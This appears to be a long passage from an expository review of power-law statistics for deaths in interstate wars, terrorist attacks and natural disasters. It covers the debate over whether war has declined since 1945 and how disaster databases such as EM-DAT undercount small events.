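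His pool includes civil wars as well as wars between states, so the result is hard to apply to wars between states alone. An exponent of 1.74 makes wars 5.5 times rarer with each unit on the scale, instead of 3.4 times, probably partly because civil wars tend to be smaller. In an article for the University of Oslo, Hjort fitted the 51 interstate wars with a more flexible curve whose tail could bend away from a power law. He estimated the bend parameter at 0.072, which is not significantly different from zero. A power law therefore describes these wars adequately, though 51 wars are too few to rule out a gentle bend.

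Random growth can produce either a log-normal or a power law. If the number of deaths in a conflict grows or shrinks by a random percentage each year, the conflict's magnitude moves up or down in random steps. After many steps, the magnitudes of such conflicts follow a bell curve, which means that their death tolls follow a log-normal. If conflicts can't shrink below some minimum size, the death tolls can follow a power law instead.

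González-Val looked for random growth in 639 pairs of consecutive years of conflict. Over most of the range, the change in deaths did not depend clearly on how many people had died the year before, as random growth requires, but conflicts with more deaths tended to grow more slowly. He had no explanation specific to wars between states because his yearly data combined them with civil wars.

### How small wars become large ones

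Clauset, Cederman, Barbara Walter and Kristian Gleditsch studied how wars become large in a 2025 preprint, which *Science Advances* published in August 2026. They considered three ways: starting with intense fighting, lasting a long time or escalating. Duration explains surprisingly little of the difference in size. A civil war in Ethiopia had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million in four years after 1946.

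*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* uses yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008, compiled by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The data cover 299 civil wars and 22 conflicts between states or involving a state abroad. The paper's escalation factor is each year's deaths divided by the previous year's.

Increases and decreases of the same size in a conflict's yearly death toll were about equally common. Each further year of a conflict carried a 10% risk that the yearly toll would roughly double and a 1% risk that it would grow tenfold or more. In 44% of cases the toll did not change, partly because PRIO had, for many conflicts, divided a total for several years evenly among them.

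The four researchers then simulated civil wars. For each one, they drew a duration, a first-year death toll and a series of escalation factors from the historical records, then added up the yearly deaths. For example, a three-year war that kills 1,000 people in its first year, escalates tenfold in the second and holds steady in the third kills 21,000 in total. Without escalation, it kills 3,000. The sizes of the simulated wars closely matched those of real civil wars. When the researchers removed escalation, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

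Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths in a year tended to become less deadly the next year. The researchers suggest that rebels run out of recruits and money sooner than governments do, or that a single country's population limits how far a civil war can escalate. Large interstate wars showed no such tendency, and the simulations suggest that this is why very large civil wars, unlike very large interstate wars, are rarer than Richardson's law predicts.

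The case for interstate wars is weaker because it rests on only 97 yearly escalation factors from 18 conflicts. The researchers couldn't distinguish these from the civil-war factors, so they used the civil-war distribution without the calming effect. They also multiplied the first-year death tolls by 20. This version came close to the 95 historical wars but produced too few of the very largest. They got a close match when they drew two escalation factors per year, which made interstate wars escalate faster.

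Those two adjustments have some justification, since interstate wars start larger and end sooner. But the researchers tried several versions and acknowledge that others also match the record. In the preprint, they claimed that escalation could "explain" Richardson's law. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, the published version, calls it only a "plausible mechanism" in its abstract, which is closer to what the simulations support.

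The model is much better at reproducing the sizes of past wars than at predicting the size of a particular war. The researchers simulated civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, starting in 2025 or 2060. Most of the forecasts ran from 1,000 to 1,000,000 deaths, a range of three units of magnitude.

### Has war declined since 1945?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over history. According to a review carried by PRIO, he describes the decline of war as jagged, reversible and mostly after 1945, with commerce and stronger states among its causes. The period since 1945, which has had no world war, is often called the long peace. Statisticians ask whether it reflects a lasting change or luck.

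Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb thought the evidence contradicted any decline, according to a talk by Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths. Taleb also accused Pinker of statistical errors. Pinker replied in *Comments on Taleb* that he had never claimed the mean of war deaths had changed, because power laws like those for wars have no calculable mean. That is a fair reply to the charge, but a decline would still have to appear in something else, such as the number of large wars or the exponent.

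Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter of the list, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The Second World War belongs to the earlier period because it began in 1939.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* tested whether chance could produce such a gap by keeping the starting year of every war and giving each one a death toll drawn at random from the whole list. Because the tolls were random, these artificial histories had no underlying trend, yet 62% of them contained a stretch of 64 years or more with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

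The 62% depends on Clauset's choice to count a peaceful stretch anywhere in the history. The list has 38 wars since 1946, at most five of them large. If each had the same 24-in-95 chance of being large, there would be five or fewer large wars only about 6% of the time. But this calculation overstates the evidence for a change, because people chose to examine the years after 1945 because those years followed the deadliest war on record. A fair figure probably lies between 6% and 62%.

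Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to show that the pattern of wars had changed. Even if no large war at all began after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. He argues that any change was too small to detect in 95 wars, but doesn't claim to have shown that there was none. He calls the apparent stability of war over two centuries of upheaval a mystery.

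### The search for a turning point

Hjort analysed the same 95 wars and reached a more hopeful conclusion. He looked for the date that marked the greatest change in the sizes of the 51 largest wars, and found 7 February 1965, during the Vietnam War. The University of Oslo article gives an α of 1.45 for the 37 wars before that date and 1.93 for the 14 after it, with a p-value of 0.007 for the difference.

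If 28 wars per century exceed the cutoff, as before, the chance of another war the size of the Second World War within 100 years is 57% with an α of 1.45 and about 2% with an α of 1.93. But an exponent estimated from 14 wars has a standard error of about 0.25, and lowering 1.93 by that much raises the chance from about 2% to 13%.

The p-value of 0.007 also overstates the evidence for a change, because it assumes that 1965 was chosen in advance, when Hjort had searched for the date with the sharpest contrast. He ran two broader tests for a change at any time. One found no significant change, and the other, which he had tuned to detect this kind of shift, gave a p-value of 0.06. He warned that the date was very uncertain and that the change was unlikely to have been so abrupt.

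He and two colleagues then developed a method that used all 95 wars. According to a talk at the University of Oslo, their curve begins at 1,000 deaths and gradually turns into a power law among the largest wars. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) found that 1950 was the most likely turning point. Håvard Nygård told Apollon, the university's research magazine, that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as those before it, a drop of 0.6 units of magnitude. Hjort said in the same article that the turning point could have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War.

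This method makes better use of the data than a count of large wars, since a general shift towards smaller wars can show up in the middle of the distribution long before it shows up at the top. But a change among medium-sized wars is weak evidence about world wars. The Oslo group's finding that wars became smaller is compatible with Clauset's failure to detect a change in the number of large ones.

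There may also have been more than one turning point. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) tested for any number of changes in war sizes, using methods designed for data with extreme values. They found changes in the early to mid-19th century, on either side of the world wars and around the end of the Cold War. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* lists their candidate dates as the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. If Fagan and colleagues are right, war sizes were not stable before 1945 either, and the improvement in 1950 offers little assurance that wars won't become larger again.

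The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought there had been no lasting decline in war. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he separated how often states start conflicts from how deadly the resulting wars become, and found that states had recently started conflicts less often. In *World War II was 75 years ago*, an article reprinted by Almendron, he wrote that countries use force against each other less than half as often as in the Cold War. That figure allows for the growth in the number of countries and leaves out pairs too far apart to fight. He doubted that changing attitudes were the cause, since conflict had been increasing until the Cold War ended and then fell abruptly.

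He found no improvement on the second question. His lab's *Trends in International Warfare* concludes that extremely lethal wars are as likely now as in the 1930s. He told the Mershon Center at Ohio State University that luck could explain any apparent decline and that the escalation process behind both world wars still exists.

The review on the PRIO site accepts his point about how often conflicts start but calls his case on war sizes "weak and confused". It notes that he failed to reject the hypothesis that the power-law slopes before and after the world wars were equal. There have been so few large wars since 1945 that such a test could miss even a substantial difference in slope. His failure to find a decline is a reason to be cautious about Pinker's claim, but it is poor evidence that the danger has stayed the same.

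### Deaths or deaths per person?

Part of the dispute is about what to measure. By Hjort's figures, the world's population grew from 0.98 billion in 1800 to 6.07 billion in 2000. Dividing each war's toll by the world population at the time therefore lowers the magnitude of a war in 2000 by 0.8 compared with a war in 1800 that had the same toll. On this measure, he found a statistically significant decline.

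Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that every additional person adds equally to the violence, wherever they live. On that assumption, population growth in Canada would increase deaths in a war in Yemen. He argues that because world population has grown so fast, dividing by it almost automatically makes war appear to decline, even if wars stay the same.

Hjort divides war deaths by world population because losing a million people is worse for a world of one billion than for a world of ten billion. Any given person is also ten times more likely to be among the dead in the smaller world. This is a good argument if the question is how dangerous war is for an individual. Clauset's objection is stronger if the question is how likely states are to fight a war that kills 10 million people, and the magnitude scale also records the number of deaths without dividing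 by population.

*Is War Less Deadly?* reports that Braumoeller's test found no good evidence of a decline in war deaths, whether measured as a total, relative to world population or relative to the populations at war. It also notes that his conclusions depend on the power law being the right model for war deaths.

González-Val measured deaths per thousand inhabitants of the countries at war, which avoids the problem of Canada and Yemen. With this measure, α rose from 1.74 to 1.90 and the fit improved, with a p-value of 0.58, but González-Val still couldn't rule out the log-normal.

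### Wars since 2003

The list that Clauset and the Oslo group used ends with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Conflicts between states have since become more common. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that researchers at a Swedish university counted more conflicts between states in 2025 than in any other year since the Second World War. PRIO counted eight, twice as many as in 2024, including Russia's war against Ukraine and fighting between India and Pakistan.

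These counts can't simply be added to the list of 95 wars, because the Swedish data include conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, while the Correlates of War threshold is 1,000. Most conflicts that small stay small, but if the 1% yearly risk of growing tenfold applied independently to each of the eight, the chance that at least one would do so in the following year would be about 8%.

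For the long peace, the number of large wars matters more. Clauset's 24 large wars in 181 years imply about three more between 2004 and late 2026, while the slower rate after 1940 implies about 1.8. The war in Ukraine has almost certainly passed the threshold for a large war, 26,625 battle deaths. If it is the only new interstate war to have done so, the slower rate explains the record somewhat better, because exactly one large war would occur about 30% of the time at that rate and 14% at the faster one.

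## Do deaths in terrorist attacks follow the same law?

Deaths in terrorist attacks also follow a power law, but a steeper one than deaths in wars between states, with an exponent of about 2.4 instead of 1.5. Small attacks therefore cause most deaths from terrorism, while the largest wars cause most deaths from war. Deaths in the individual attacks and battles within a war also have exponents near 2.5, so much of the difference comes from comparing single events with whole wars.

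### The attacks and their exponent

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) extended Richardson's work on wars to terrorism. It used a database begun by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and continued by the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. The database covers violence meant to create fear for political purposes, and each entry is an attack on one target in one city on one day. By June 2006 it listed more than 28,000 attacks since 1968, 9,101 of them deadly.

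The 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths gave an exponent of 2.38 ± 0.06. A later version of the data, with 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2007, gave an exponent of 2.4 above a cutoff of 10 deaths. A goodness-of-fit test like the one for wars gave a p-value of 0.40, so the power law is plausible.

Clauset and colleagues also used a published model of where attacks happen to try to predict death tolls from a country's politics and income. The model never predicted as many as 10 deaths for a single attack, although the deadliest attack in the data killed 2,749 people.

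They then fitted the law separately by weapon and by type of country. These fits count injuries as well as deaths, so their exponents aren't directly comparable with 2.38. Across all attacks, the exponent for deaths and injuries combined is 2.48.

| Attacks | Number | Exponent (deaths plus injuries) | Rarer, per unit, by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| In OECD countries | 1,244 | 2.02 ± 0.09 | 10 |
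| In other countries | 9,634 | 2.51 ± 0.07 | 32 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 2.52 ± 0.07 | 33 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 2.37 ± 0.05 | 23 |
| Knives | 254 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 40 |
| Fire | 133 | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 8 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 3 |

Attacks in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were less common, but a larger share of them were severe. Wealth may not be the reason, because eight countries, led by Turkey, had 84% of the OECD attacks. Clauset and colleagues concluded that politics must matter as well. The figure for chemical and biological weapons is very weak. It is based on 19 attacks, and the database exaggerates the casualties of the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo.

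Until 1998 the database recorded mainly international attacks, in which attacker and target came from different countries, and the exponent for deaths stayed around 2. The exponent rose to about 2.5 when the compilers began to include many more domestic attacks. These tend to be smaller, so the rise probably reflects the wider coverage rather than a change in terrorism.

### What the steeper exponent means

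At an exponent of 2.4, attacks become about 25 times rarer (10^1.4) with each unit of magnitude, and the total deaths in each band fall to about 40% (10^−0.4) of those in the band below. Under the fitted law, among attacks that kill at least 10 people, those that kill 10 to 100 cause about 60% of the deaths, those that kill 100 to 1,000 cause 24%, and larger ones cause 16%. In wars between states, the larger events cause most of the deaths.

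The theoretical mean is also finite, at about 35 deaths for attacks above a cutoff of 10. A single attack can shift the average noticeably, but it can't dominate the total as a world war does. The attack on New York in 2001 accounts for about 7% of the deaths in the 2006 data, whereas the two world wars account for about 60% of the deaths in Richardson's catalogue.

### How improbable was 11 September?

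The database lists the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three events, one each for New York, Washington and Shanksville, Pennsylvania. The New York attack killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next largest attack, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007 that killed about 500. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the New York attack was an outlier or was reasonably likely given the rest of the record.

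The chance of an attack at least as deadly as the one on New York can be roughly estimated with the same calculation as for another Second World War. Between 1968 and 2007, 994 attacks killed at least 10 people. With an exponent of 2.4, roughly one in 2,600 such attacks should be at least that deadly, so the chance of at least one among the 994 is about 32%.

Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data, drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks and fitted a curve to each. They tried a power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential. The last two eventually fall faster than any power law.

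| Curve for the largest attacks | Chance of at least one attack this large, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, cutoff estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, cutoff of 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The data couldn't show which curve was right, so the main estimate is a range of 11% to 35%. Using other data or cutoffs widens the range. A power law fitted to the Global Terrorism Database gave 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. For attacks in OECD countries alone, the estimate was 3% with a cutoff chosen by the algorithm and 23% with a cutoff of 10 deaths.

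None of these figures is below 1%, the threshold under which Clauset and Woodard would have called the attack statistically unlikely. But their method treats every attack as an independent draw from one worldwide distribution. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, doubted that all types of attack belong in the same distribution. With an exponent of 2.4, there is a 5% chance that the largest of 994 attacks kills more than about 12,000 people, and it is hard to see how anyone could kill that many with knives.

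Mohler also examined bombings, which had the highest estimate of any weapon, at 37%. The fitted line matched the medium-sized bombings well but missed the 40 to 50 deadliest. When he let the slope change at 80 deaths, the estimate fell to about 4%. He chose that cutoff by eye and acknowledged that there might be too few attacks to fit a separate slope. Even so, the nearly tenfold drop shows that the estimate depends heavily on a few dozen attacks.

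The intervals in the table may also be too narrow. In another discussion of the paper, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran the same procedure on artificial data with a known true probability. In two of their six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained that probability only 64% and 71% of the time.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in their *Rejoinder*, answered that more flexible curves risk fitting noise in the largest events, and that statisticians have no clear way to compare curves fitted above different cutoffs. They gave some priority to the power law because it was the only candidate with a published explanation for terrorism, a preference that is reasonable only if the explanation is sound.

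White (2013) pointed out that an 11–35% chance over 40 years is a daily chance of around 1 in 100,000, which sounds far less alarming. He also questioned how well the past can predict rare human acts. In 1864, a forecaster relying only on the record would have expected no assassinations of American presidents, but three were assassinated between 1865 and 1901.

For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19–46% chance of another attack on this scale if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year. At 400 a year the chance was 4–12%, and at 10,000 a year it was 64–94%. The forecast depended more on the number of attacks than on the choice of curve.

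Their data cover the 40 years to 2007, so the estimates predate the rise of Islamic State and the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. The 2026 study of escalation by Clauset and others deals with wars, so it doesn't update these figures. A current estimate would need a new fit that includes the attacks since 2007.

### Single events inside wars

Bohorquez, Gourley and Dixon (2009), in *Common ecology quantifies human insurgency*, counted the casualties of each event in insurgencies, including those in Iraq, Afghanistan, Peru and Colombia, and found exponents near 2.5. Gilbert (2009), in *Modellers claim wars are predictable*, quotes the team's leader, the physicist Neil Johnson, as calling the pattern "universal". Clauset and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of this claim because their own exponents varied so much between weapons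 and countries.

Spagat, Johnson and two colleagues later tried to derive the exponent for whole wars from the one for single events. In *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, they simulated 1,000 wars. They gave each war its own exponent for single events, drawn from a bell curve centred on 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a number of events drawn from a log-normal distribution. They generated a death toll for every event and added up the tolls in each war. In samples of 100 simulated wars, the exponent for these totals was mostly between 1.5 and 1.7, as it is for real wars.

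The lower exponent comes from differences between wars. A few simulated wars have both very many events and an unusually high share of large ones, and their huge totals flatten the curve. If every war had the same number of events and an exponent of 2.5, the largest totals would also follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5, because a single enormous event would make up most of each total.

About 16% of the simulated wars have an exponent below 2, which in theory makes the average death toll per event infinite. The choice of bell curve therefore probably accounts for part of the result, although Spagat and his colleagues report similar outcomes with other spreads. They show that the two exponents are compatible, but they drew the death tolls directly from power laws, so the simulation can't explain why the death tolls of single events follow a power law.

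### Groups that merge and break up

Johnson and his colleagues have an explanation, which they first applied to Colombia and Iraq in *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism*. In their computer model, an insurgent force has a fixed total strength, divided among units. Each step picks a unit at random, with a chance proportional to its strength. Usually this unit merges with another, chosen the same way, but occasionally it breaks up into units of strength 1. In *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism*, a break-up happens about once in 100 steps. After many steps, the mix of small and large units stops changing.

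The exponent follows from this balance. Let ν be the chance of a break-up and g(s) the share of the force's total strength in units of strength s. A unit of strength s disappears if the computer picks it or if another unit merges with it. A new one forms when two smaller units whose strengths add up to s merge. Once the mix has settled, units disappear as fast as they form:

(2 − ν) g(s) = (1 − ν) Σ g(r) g(s − r)

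The sum runs over every r from 1 to s − 1. When break-ups are rare, g(s) falls roughly as s^(−1.5) over a wide range. Dividing this share by s gives the relative number of units, which falls as s^(−2.5). The curve bends down at the largest sizes because no unit can be stronger than the whole force.

This gives an exponent of 2.5 for the strengths of units. Death tolls have the same exponent under the model's assumption that stronger units kill proportionally more people in each attack. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) extends the model to terrorist cells but relies on the same kind of assumption.

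The best available evidence counts against this assumption. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) studied nearly 400 organisations active between 1968 and 2008. Larger and more experienced organisations attacked more often, but their individual attacks were no deadlier. This doesn't refute the model, since one organisation can contain many units of different strengths. A direct test would have to follow those units as they merged and split, which can't be done from death tolls alone.

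Data on insurgencies have their own gaps. In *On The Ecology of Human Insurgency* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), the data scientist Drew Conway noted that Bohorquez and colleagues relied on media reports, which cover Iraqi cities better than Afghan villages and miss failed attacks. He also doubted that a pattern in death tolls could reveal how insurgents make decisions.

A process without any merging or splitting can produce the same law. Clauset and colleagues suggested in 2007 that an attack's potential toll grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that the plan goes ahead falls exponentially because of arrests, deaths or second thoughts. They called this a toy model. Its exponent is 1 plus the ratio of the rate at which plans fail to the rate at which potential tolls grow. To get 2.4, each doubling of the potential toll must cut the plan's chance of going ahead to about 38% of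 what it was. A good fit to a power law therefore can't show which explanation is right.

Johnson's model has also become harder to refute. Spagat and his colleagues argue that its validity doesn't depend on an exponent of 2.5, because a fuller version with two opposing forces can produce other exponents and departures from a power law. This makes the model more realistic, but it also makes an exponent near 2.5 weaker evidence for it.

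### What counts as one event?

The exponent depends on what the compilers count as one event. Even databases meant to list single events contain entries that combine several. In Iraq Body Count, for example, a single entry can cover all the bodies delivered to a Baghdad morgue in a month, which may come from many separate killings. In the Uppsala data on the civil war in Angola, 36% of the entries combine several events. When Spagat and his colleagues left these out, the p-value for the power law rose from 0.14 to 0.81.

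Richardson had the same difficulty deciding where one war ended and another began. Counting the 11 September attacks separately or together hardly changes the magnitude, which is 3.44 for New York alone and 3.47 for all of them. The choice matters much more for a long campaign, whose hundreds of small attacks could be entered as a single large event. Clauset and Gleditsch found that larger organisations kill more people because they attack more often, which suggests that a list with one entry per organisation would have a lower exponent than a list of attacks. It would be fairer to compare whole wars with that list. Single terrorist attacks are better compared with the single events of an insurgency, which have nearly the same exponent.

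## Which deadly events do the databases leave out?

EM-DAT, the largest public database of disasters, leaves out wars, terrorist attacks, pandemics and most disasters that kill fewer than ten people. Databases of armed conflict have higher minimums, from 25 deaths a year up to 1,000. How many deaths a minimum leaves out depends on the exponent. A minimum of ten excludes almost none of the deaths in earthquakes or wars, but it could exclude more than half of those in terrorist attacks. EM-DAT misses about a fifth of the deaths in floods and landslides.

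### EM-DAT's entry rule

CRED, a Belgian research centre that studies how disasters affect people's health, started EM-DAT in 1988 at the University of Louvain. The name is short for Emergency Events Database, and the records go back to 1900. According to EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a disaster must meet at least one of three conditions:

- at least ten deaths, counting missing people as dead;
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless;
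- a call for international assistance or a declaration of emergency.

Secondary criteria apply mainly to past disasters without usable numbers. Such a disaster can qualify if, for example, it was the worst in a country or region, or if it did considerable damage. The compilers also want at least two separate sources before they publish a record (Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, 2025, *EM-DAT*).

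EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* limits the database to natural hazards and unintentional accidents, which excludes conflict, violence and terrorism. Delforge and colleagues add that the database has never covered pandemics. It therefore omits the world wars and the influenza of 1918–1919. It does include the Chinese famine of 1958–1961, which it classifies as a hydrological disaster, in the same group as floods and landslides. *Incompleteness of natural disaster data and its implications* (2024) notes that the famine is the only disaster in that group since 1950 with more than 100,000 deaths. Weather and government policy both contributed to the famine, and a different classification would remove the group's deadliest event since 1950.

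### The thresholds as magnitudes

EM-DAT's minimum is ten deaths (magnitude 1), and databases of armed conflict start higher. The political scientist Peter Brecke, for example, set a minimum of 32 deaths (magnitude 1.5) for his catalogue of conflicts since 1400.

DesInventar, another disaster database, sets almost no minimum size for the events it records. It began in late 1993 as a project of LA RED, a network of disaster researchers in Latin America who thought that attention to great catastrophes had made thousands of small disasters a year invisible. DesInventar's methodological guide (2009) requires only that an event had some adverse effect, so a lightning strike that kills one person counts but a flood on empty land doesn't.

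| Database | Minimum for an entry | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| DesInventar | any adverse effect | none |
| EM-DAT | 10 deaths, or another criterion | 1 |
| Uppsala Conflict Data Program | 25 battle deaths in a year | 1.4 |
| Brecke | 32 deaths | 1.5 |
| Richardson's list of conflicts | about 300 deaths | 2.5 |
| Correlates of War | 1,000 battle deaths | 3 |

The Uppsala figure isn't quite comparable with the others because it applies to a single year. A conflict that killed 24 people a year for 40 years would never qualify, even though its 960 deaths would put it just short of magnitude 3.

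Combining these databases into one chart like Richardson's would leave a gap at the lower end. An avalanche that kills 12 people belongs in EM-DAT, but a feud between two armed groups that kills as many in a year belongs in neither EM-DAT nor the Uppsala list of conflicts. Terrorism databases fill part of the gap, since they include even attacks that killed nobody, but not every small clash is terrorism. Richardson had the same trouble with riots and raids.

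A database's inclusion threshold does not affect a fitted exponent as long as the lower cutoff for the fit is well above it. For wars between states, the best cutoff was 7,061 deaths and the threshold was 1,000, so the missing small wars had no effect on the exponent of 1.53, though they do matter for questions about totals.

### What a minimum of ten would hide

Suppose a power law held all the way down to one death. The share of events that kill fewer than t people would then be

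1 − t^(−(α − 1))

and, if α is above 2, those events would cause this share of all deaths:

1 − t^(−(α − 2))

For terrorist attacks, α is about 2.4. With t = 10, the first formula gives 1 − 10^(−1.4), or 96% of attacks, and the second gives 1 − 10^(−0.4), or 60% of deaths. A database that used only EM-DAT's death criterion would therefore miss most deaths from terrorism.

The second formula doesn't work for wars, because their exponent is below 2 and the calculation needs an upper limit. If the largest possible war kills U people, the share of deaths in wars with fewer than t deaths is

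(t^(2 − α) − 1) / (U^(2 − α) − 1)

If α is 1.53 and the Second World War is the upper limit, a minimum of ten deaths per war would exclude 70% of wars but less than 0.1% of deaths. A minimum of 1,000 would exclude 97% of wars but only about 1% of deaths.

This calculation is idealised. Nobody has shown that either law holds down to a single death, and the fit for wars starts at thousands of deaths. The terrorism data that Clauset and Woodard used allow a rough check. Of 13,274 deadly attacks, 994 killed at least ten people, so 93% killed fewer than ten, compared with 96% in the calculation. Although the percentages are close, if the law held there would be at least 25,000 deadly attacks for those 994, nearly twice as many as the database has. Either small attacks are rarer than the law implies or the compilers missed many of them.

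### What EM-DAT misses in practice

*Incompleteness of natural disaster data and its implications* made a similar estimate for real disasters between 2000 and 2019. For each type of disaster, the study plotted the number of disasters with at least a given death toll on logarithmic axes. It then extended the straight part of the curve down to one death and compared the result with the number of fatal disasters in EM-DAT. The exponents below are the study's slopes plus 1.

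| Type of disaster | Exponent α | Share of fatal events in EM-DAT | Missed deaths per year | Share of deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysical (mostly earthquakes) | 1.46 | 92% | 4 | 0.01% |
| Meteorological (mostly storms) | 1.81 | 39% | 305 | 2% |
| Hydrological (mostly floods) | 1.96 | 16% | 1,465 | 19% |

Earthquakes have nearly the same exponent as wars, and a few enormous earthquakes cause most of the deaths. Floods have an exponent near 2, so each band of the magnitude scale has about as many deaths as the next, and a database that leaves out most of the lowest band misses many deaths.

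The missing events include disasters that fell short of EM-DAT's criteria and disasters that met them but that the compilers never heard about. The estimate also depends on the straight line continuing below ten deaths. Two more detailed databases, one of storms in the United States and one of earthquakes worldwide, support this because both follow a nearly straight line down to a single death. Neither includes many floods, however, so the 16% figure has the weakest support of the three, even though it matters most.

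### A ragged lower edge

EM-DAT includes some disasters with fewer than ten deaths, because a disaster has to meet only one of its criteria. A flood that kills three people (magnitude 0.48) and makes 100 homeless qualifies, but a bus crash that kills nine people and hurts nobody else doesn't. The records below magnitude 1 therefore cover only small disasters that affected many other people or led a government to act, and they don't represent small disasters in general.

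Delforge and colleagues plotted total deaths by size of disaster. Disasters with fewer than ten deaths caused some of the total, but far less than those with 10 to 19. If the exponent were 2 down to disasters with a single death, those with fewer than ten would cause about three times as many deaths as those with 10 to 19.

The figures for 2025 suggest that many recorded disasters are near the cutoff for inclusion. EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026) counts 358 disasters from natural hazards that year, with 16,607 deaths as of 17 March 2026. Earthquakes in Myanmar and Afghanistan killed 3,820 and 2,200 people, and the ten deadliest disasters caused 68% of the deaths. The other 348 killed an average of 15 people each. A few larger disasters raise that average, so many of the 348 probably killed fewer than ten.

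EM-DAT also keeps a separate record for each country a disaster affects. Cyclone Senyar killed 1,109 people in Indonesia and worsened floods in Thailand that killed at least 276. These two records have magnitudes of 3.04 and 2.44, but combined as one event they would have a magnitude of 3.14. Richardson faced the same choice with the First World War, which he counted as either one war or five.

### How better reporting mimics a rise in disasters

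The number of recorded weather disasters has grown four- to tenfold since 1960. The Asian Development Bank and the World Meteorological Organization, both using EM-DAT, treated the increase as real and attributed it to climate change. *Incompleteness of natural disaster data and its implications* argues that most of the increase came from better reporting of small disasters.

Suppose 1,000 fatal floods happen every year, and their death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 2. About 100 of them kill at least ten people, ten kill at least 100 and one kills at least 1,000. If journalists and aid agencies at first notice only the floods with 1,000 deaths or more, and later notice every flood with ten or more, the yearly count rises from 1 to 100 even though the floods have not changed. Recorded deaths rise much less, only tripling if no flood kills more than 10,000 people.

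EM-DAT's older records look like the early part of this example. For the 1950s, the database lists about as many floods and landslides that killed 100 to 999 people as killed 10 to 99. Until about 1990, it lists more that killed 100 to 999 than killed 1 to 9. With the recent exponent, each band should have about nine times as many events as the band above it. In the middle of the scale, where reporting has been good for longer, the number of recorded events has changed little since 1960.

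For floods and landslides, the record seems to be complete above magnitude 3 from the 1950s and above roughly magnitude 2 from about 1980. Even now, it is slightly incomplete at magnitude 1. The earthquake record is better, and includes nearly all earthquakes that killed more than 1,000 people since 1900 and nearly all that killed at least ten since 1970. Seismographs around the world detect large earthquakes, so people know where to look for a disaster.

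The argument assumes that the mix of large and small disasters was similar in the past. The same study found that large weather disasters have recently become somewhat rarer relative to small ones, probably because of better warnings and relief. But this change is too small to explain the old records. Raising an exponent from 1.8 to 1.96, for example, raises the ratio between neighbouring bands from about 6 to 9, while the ratio for the 1950s is about 1.

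After allowing for the missing reports, the study found that the true number of fatal disasters had been fairly stable over the long term, except for a temporary increase in weather disasters between 1980 and 2000, which it tentatively attributes to El Niño. Yearly deaths have also been roughly constant since about 1960, so the average person's risk has fallen as the population has grown.

The EM-DAT team recommends leaving data from before 2000 out of trend analyses, and has labelled those records "Historic" since September 2023. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* links the rise in recorded disasters that began in the 1960s to the creation of the American government's disaster office, which started compiling data in 1973, and to satellites, personal computers and the web. Coverage also varies by country. Of the 275 heatwaves on record between 2000 and 2024, 32% were in seven countries: Japan, India,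 Pakistan, the United States, Belgium, France and the United Kingdom. Sub-Saharan Africa has some of the poorest coverage of heatwaves and of disasters generally.

### Deaths missing from large disasters

Databases also miss deaths in events far above their thresholds. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the government at first reported 64 deaths. Researchers it later commissioned put the toll at 2,975, including people who died in the following months as hospitals lost power and medical supplies ran out. Matheus de Souza, a doctoral student in disaster science, describes the case in *Disaster Data’s Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*, published by In Development. The revision raised the hurricane's magnitude from 1.8 to 3.47, the same as the 11 September attacks. The new toll was 46 times the old one, whereas Richardson had expected death tolls to be right to within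 a factor of three.

Heat causes similar revisions. *The 2024 Emergency Events Database Archive* (2026) gives 89,030 deaths from 604 disasters in 2024. That total includes 62,557 deaths from a single estimate for the European summer, which the compilers added later. Without it, the total would be about 26,500.

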